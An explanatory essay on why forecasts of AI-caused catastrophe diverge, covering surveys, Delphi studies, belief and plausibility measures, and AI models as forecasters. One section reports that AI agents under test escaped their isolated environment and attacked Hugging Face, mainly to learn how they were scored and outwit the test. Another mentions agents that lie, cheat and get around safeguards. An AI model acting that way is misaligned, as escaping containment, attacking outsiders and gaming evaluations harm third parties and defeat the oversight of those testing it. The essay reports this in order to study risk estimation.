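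The commenter who thought the tournament had attracted unusually open-minded experts suggested that, for comparison, FRI recruit academics and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects and offer them the same chance to take part. He predicted that those who accepted would also give high estimates. If he is right, the experts' high figures may reflect who volunteers for such a tournament more than what they do for a living.

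Clancy's conclusion about whether to speed up science depends partly on whether he believes the experts or the superforecasters. By his calculation, the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. He leans towards the superforecasters, although he works for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on catastrophic risks. This is only one person's judgement, but it shows that people don't always adopt the view that would make their employer's work seem most urgent.

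### Where mistakes cost money

Insurers lose money on claims if they set premiums too low, and lose customers if they set them too high. An insurer that expects 100 house fires a year and gets 200 learns of its mistake within a year. Mistakes about rare disasters are much harder to detect. An insurer that ignores an earthquake with an annual probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% chance of seeing no such earthquake for 50 years. If the earthquake then bankrupts the company, it never pays the full cost of its mistake. Similarly, a forecaster who underestimated the risk of extinction would face no penalty if it happened.

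Sponsors may have influenced even the earthquake estimates of the 1980s, since the power industry's study gave lower means than the regulator's. But one extreme expert could account for much of that gap. The shared model that followed removed the differences in both sponsor and method, so its results can't be used to separate their effects.

Frequent observations limit how much such motives can matter. Astronomers who track asteroids benefit when the public worries about impacts, yet they cut their estimate for 2024 YR4 almost to zero as soon as new observations required it. Anyone who had kept the higher estimate would soon have lost credibility. Karger made a similar comparison with economics, where professional forecasters have answered surveys about inflation since the 1960s. AI researchers have no such regular check on their estimates of extinction risk.

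### Disagreement without a stake

People with little financial stake in AI also disagree about its risks, which suggests that financial incentives don't explain most of the disagreement. In the summer of 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe, according to Astral Codex Ten. That was nearly three times the median of the tournament's superforecasters, though few people in either group made their living from AI. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus may be especially popular with people who already worry about such risks. If so, the gap would reflect who chooses to forecast there, not how they earn their living.

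People with the same stake also disagree. Field cites a survey by the research group AI Impacts in which about 40% of the responding NeurIPS authors gave catastrophic outcomes from AI more than a 10% chance. Most of them do similar work for similar employers, so differences in their jobs can't easily explain why they split so evenly.

Careers and funding therefore probably explain only a small part of the disagreement between individuals. Selection may explain much more of the gap between groups, because a panel's median estimate depends on which experts agree to join. The lack of feedback lets people on both sides keep their estimates for decades without penalty, but it probably did not create the disagreement.

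## Substitutes for precedent in AI risk: benchmarks, incidents and repeated surveys

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, so a government that relies on one needs some other reason to trust it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no published figure for AI deserves that trust. They reissued the piece in October 2026, when they thought such figures had more influence on policy than ever but were no more rigorous. Other researchers have tried to make up for the lack of precedent with measurements of what AI can do, reports of incidents, and repeated surveys.

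### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

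A theory can replace past cases if it is reliable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids, because asteroids are a purely physical system. An AI catastrophe would depend on companies, governments and future machines, and nobody has a tested theory of how they would behave.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, which deserves trust if the forecaster has been right about similar questions. The 2022 tournament supports Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, because short-run accuracy did not help identify whose long-run estimates to trust.

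Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's guess doesn't meet that standard. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) on its panel of AI experts.

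Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works well against treating a 10% chance of extinction like an insurer's figure, but it is less helpful for deciding what to do instead. They remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. That is also a judgement about probability, made without past cases, a tested theory or a forecaster with a relevant record. A government that ignores the risk from AI is likewise acting as if the probability were low. The demand for a public justification is more persuasive when applied to expensive restrictions than to cheap precautions, which could be worthwhile even if the risk is small.

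Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor, but in *Science and speculation* (2026) she expresses some sympathy with them. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are good evidence. Scientists are slow to reach conclusions because they want evidence strong enough to convince people with very different priors. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached a consensus. Cotra still prefers policy based on science because she thinks looser standards would be more likely to lead to vaccine bans than to good rules for AI.

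Cotra worries that AI is changing too fast for those standards. In a randomised trial, METR found that AI tools from early 2025 seemed to make open-source developers slightly slower. When it tried to study tools from late 2025, the design failed because developers dropped out or changed their tasks for fear of having to work without AI. Cotra still thinks scientists have a chance of agreeing in time to support serious technical standards, because they can now observe AI agents that lie, cheat and get around safeguards. It is reasonable to hope for agreement about how AI behaves, but less clear that this would lead to agreement about extinction.

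### Belief and plausibility

Some of the disagreement may come from asking experts for a single probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes two other measures. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that the next roll will be a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

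An expert on AI could divide 100% in the same way between certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

In FRI's debate, the sceptics' median estimate of existential risk from AI was initially 0.1%, and the concerned participants' was 25%. Lohn shows that the two groups could have had the same belief in a catastrophe.

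| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of catastrophe (belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
| Probability | 0.1% | 25% |

On these figures, the groups would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for such figures, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest different levels of belief as well.

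The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, so when ignorance is high, small changes in certainty can change the probability a lot. If a concerned participant's certainty were 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.1% against it, her probability would rise from 25% to 50%, although she would still be 99.8% ignorant.

Combining experts' beliefs is also difficult, because the result depends on how the analyst treats the rest of each expert's belief. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest represents ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%. If the rest instead represents belief that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4.2%, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same articles,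 Lohn suggests a method that behaves more like an average.

He acknowledges that different rules can give strange and varied results, and that anyone who uses belief and plausibility is still trying to quantify the unknowable. He recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side, as well as how likely the event is. This is easy to do and would help to locate disagreements. But a minister who is told that a catastrophe has a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85% still doesn't know how much to spend on preventing it.

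### From capability to catastrophe

Benchmarks are the closest thing to a shared record in AI, because people who disagree about the future can look at the same scores. Researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities have changed as the systems have improved. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that they gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in 2024. However, when the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain why the answers to such similar questions were 56 years apart.

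Researchers also disagree about what AI can already do. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

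Even people who agree about AI's abilities need several more premises to get from those abilities to a catastrophe:

1. AI can do in the real world what it does in tests.
2. People give it enough access to cause serious harm.
3. It pursues a harmful goal, or someone uses it for one.
4. Safeguards and human responses fail to stop it.
5. The harm becomes large enough to count as a catastrophe.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that AI will acquire the necessary abilities. One gives each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, and the other gives each a 25% chance. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are 15% and 0.09%, about 170-fold apart. These figures are made up, but the groups in FRI's debate were just as far apart at the end, even though both gave AI about a 90% chance of outperforming people at nearly all mental tasks by 2100. Laboratory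 experiments can test some of the premises, as the trial with novice biologists did for the first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some idea of how much AI's capabilities affect experts' estimates. From 19 May to 10 June 2026, FRI asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030, one of slow progress in which AI is no more than a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

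| AI catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Experts put the risk by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress, so they treat capability as evidence about the risk. But if every expert's estimate rose fivefold, the ratios between them would stay the same and the gaps in percentage points would become five times as wide. Progress would bring the estimates closer only if sceptics responded to it more strongly than everyone else.

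### A possible near miss

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they found about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack, mainly to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it.

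Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to begin with agents that escape, cooperate and attack outsiders could reasonably call this a near miss. Someone else could answer that the agents were cheating on a test, and that much more would have had to go wrong before they threatened humanity. Analysts of nuclear war disagree about false alarms in the same way.

Even if experts agreed on how to interpret the breach, their estimates would not necessarily converge. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned researcher puts it at 25%. Both judge that the breach was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Under Bayes' rule, each person's odds double, so the sceptic's estimate rises to 0.2% and the researcher's to 40%. The ratio between the estimates falls from 250 to 200, but the gap grows from about 25 percentage points to about 40.

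An incident can also lower the risk by making people more careful. Some members of FRI's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Two people who agree that the breach revealed a serious danger could therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions, depending on how they expect governments and companies to respond.

No survey seems to have asked the same people for probabilities both before and after the breach. FRI's panel answered a month before it, and AI Impacts last ran its survey in December 2024. In the Cybernews poll, taken afterwards, 30% of researchers found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible and 8% found it not at all plausible. Without the same researchers' answers from June, these figures cannot show whether the breach changed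 anyone's mind. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI, but people can agree on policy while holding very different views of the probabilities.

Individual statements are no substitute for repeated surveys. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His change of view doesn't show that other people's estimates have moved closer to his or to one another's, though it may well be justified.

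People with inside knowledge of AI companies also disagree about the risk. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. According to SMARTmania, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety team members are over-represented, so the spread across all employees is probably wider.

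Smaller accidents might eventually give forecasters a base rate, if they become common enough to count. FRI asked for the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters are usually less worried than experts, but here they were slightly more worried. A global catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill more than 800 million people, about 16 million times as many as 50, so estimating its risk from a count of smaller accidents would require an enormous extrapolation.

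### Asking experts three times

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from one another without meeting. Each expert first answers alone. The organisers then show everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts can revise their answers. The organisers may repeat this several times. Anonymity protects a junior expert from having to contradict a famous one, but it doesn't remove the pressure to conform.

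From September to November 2025, researchers at MIT used this method in a study with 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, the worst of which was "catastrophic".

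The average probability of catastrophic harm was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, but both figures fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions.

The published results focus on the experts' final answers and do not show whether the spread of their probabilities narrowed between rounds. The organisers set a consensus threshold for who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, but not for how severe the harm would be. They found that the experts' judgements of severity differed most in the probability given to catastrophic outcomes, and concluded that the method exposes such disagreements rather than resolving them.

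Even a measured fall in the spread of answers would have been hard to interpret. The experts saw charts of one another's answers, which may have encouraged conformity. But the forms for later rounds were pre-filled with each expert's previous answers, so leaving them unchanged took no effort.

The organisers report that experts disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, such as misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with some precedent, such as cybercrime. This suggests that historical data helps experts agree, but different experts rated different risks, and some risks can be defined more precisely than others.

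### What counts as a catastrophe

The study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is about 70 times the 0.3% that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave to an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, but the two estimates are for very different events. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the panel's unconditional estimates, which the table compares with other recent results.

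| Survey | Event | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Delphi study, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| FRI panel, 2026 | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median expert) |
| FRI panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.3% (median expert) |
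| FRI panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 | 2% (median expert) |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 10% (median) |

Ordinary losses can add up to the $100 billion threshold. The FBI recorded almost $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, which would exceed $100 billion over five years at the same rate, though not all of this crime involves AI. Experts could therefore disagree about whether such losses are a catastrophe, depending on whether they add up losses over five years or imagine a single disaster. The MIT researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. They also counted global democratic collapse, which need not kill anyone, as a catastrophe.

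The choice of experts affects the estimate even when the definition of a catastrophe stays the same. FRI used the same definition for its 2022 tournament and its 2026 panel, but the tournament's experts gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the panel's experts gave it 5%. AI had improved enormously in the meantime, and both of FRI's scenarios imply that faster progress should have raised the estimate. The panel's experts also gave a lower chance of a catastrophe from any cause, 10% compared with 20%. The most likely explanation is that FRI recruited a less pessimistic group the second time, not that experts became less worried.

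Asking the same panel members the same question repeatedly avoids this problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separate the variation in the panel's forecasts into disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose one expert's forecast is centred on 40 and another's on 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The variance within each forecast and the variance between the two centres are both 100, so disagreement accounts for half of the total. Murphy and colleagues find a roughly even split across all of the panel's questions, so about half of the variation would remain even if the experts agreed completely.

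### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts conducted the latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed responses from 1,580 people. Portfolio combines three versions of the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. In the combined results, the average probability is 18%, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, while 26% gave at least 25%.

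The median for the general version of the question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which overstates the change in opinion. People prefer round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their answers. The share who gave at least 10% was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and only just over half in 2024. The average rose much less than the median, from 16.2% in 2023 (as quoted by Kestin and Soares) to 18.3% in 2024. The two surveys also had different respondents, so comparing them cannot show whether any individual became more worried.

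About 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not respond. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an earlier invitation because he thought the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. For example, if 51% of respondents would give at least a 10% chance, but only 20% of non-respondents would, the share of everyone contacted is about 23%, though nobody knows how the non-respondents would have answered. The survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work, and this could bias the results in either direction.

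People who work on catastrophic risks give a much higher figure. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

Even some people who estimate the risk agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such estimates have little support. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a BBC interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

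### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard that shows AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks and the median of those forecasts. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median forecast probability of an AI-related catastrophe was 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by 2050. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

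The models agree with one another much more than people do, but this is weak evidence that they are right because they learned from much of the same text. Comparing their answers with earlier human forecasts also suggests that they may be partly repeating those forecasts.

| Catastrophe by 2100 | AI models, 2026 | Panel experts, 2026 | Tournament experts, 2022 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 |
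|---|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 12.3% | 5% | 12% | 2.13% |
| From any cause | 19% | 10% | 20% | 9.05% |

The models' medians are almost the same as those of the tournament's experts, which have been public since 2023 and are probably in the models' training data. The models may therefore have learned the experts' answers, although two matching numbers could be a coincidence and the models would also have encountered the superforecasters' lower figures.

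The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions in July 2026. This is good evidence that models can forecast events whose outcomes soon become known, but it doesn't show that they can forecast extinction, for the same reason that superforecasters' records don't. The models forecast only a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 12 months, so a year without one will provide almost no evidence about their accuracy.

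A model could still add something by finding a mistake in an argument or connecting results that no single person has read. It can also answer the same question under many conditions, which would tire a person. FRI asked each model to assume faster AI progress over the following six months, at the 75th percentile of the model's own forecast for an index of AI capabilities. The models' estimates of the probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 then rose by a typical factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The models evidently link greater capability to greater risk, as the human experts do, but they may have learned that link from what the experts wrote.

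Researchers could test the models in ways that are impossible with people. They could put the same question to two copies of a model trained before July 2026 and give only one a report on the Hugging Face breach. The difference between the answers would show how much the report changed the forecast. Finding out whether the models are repeating human estimates would be far more expensive, because researchers would have to train a model on text without those estimates.
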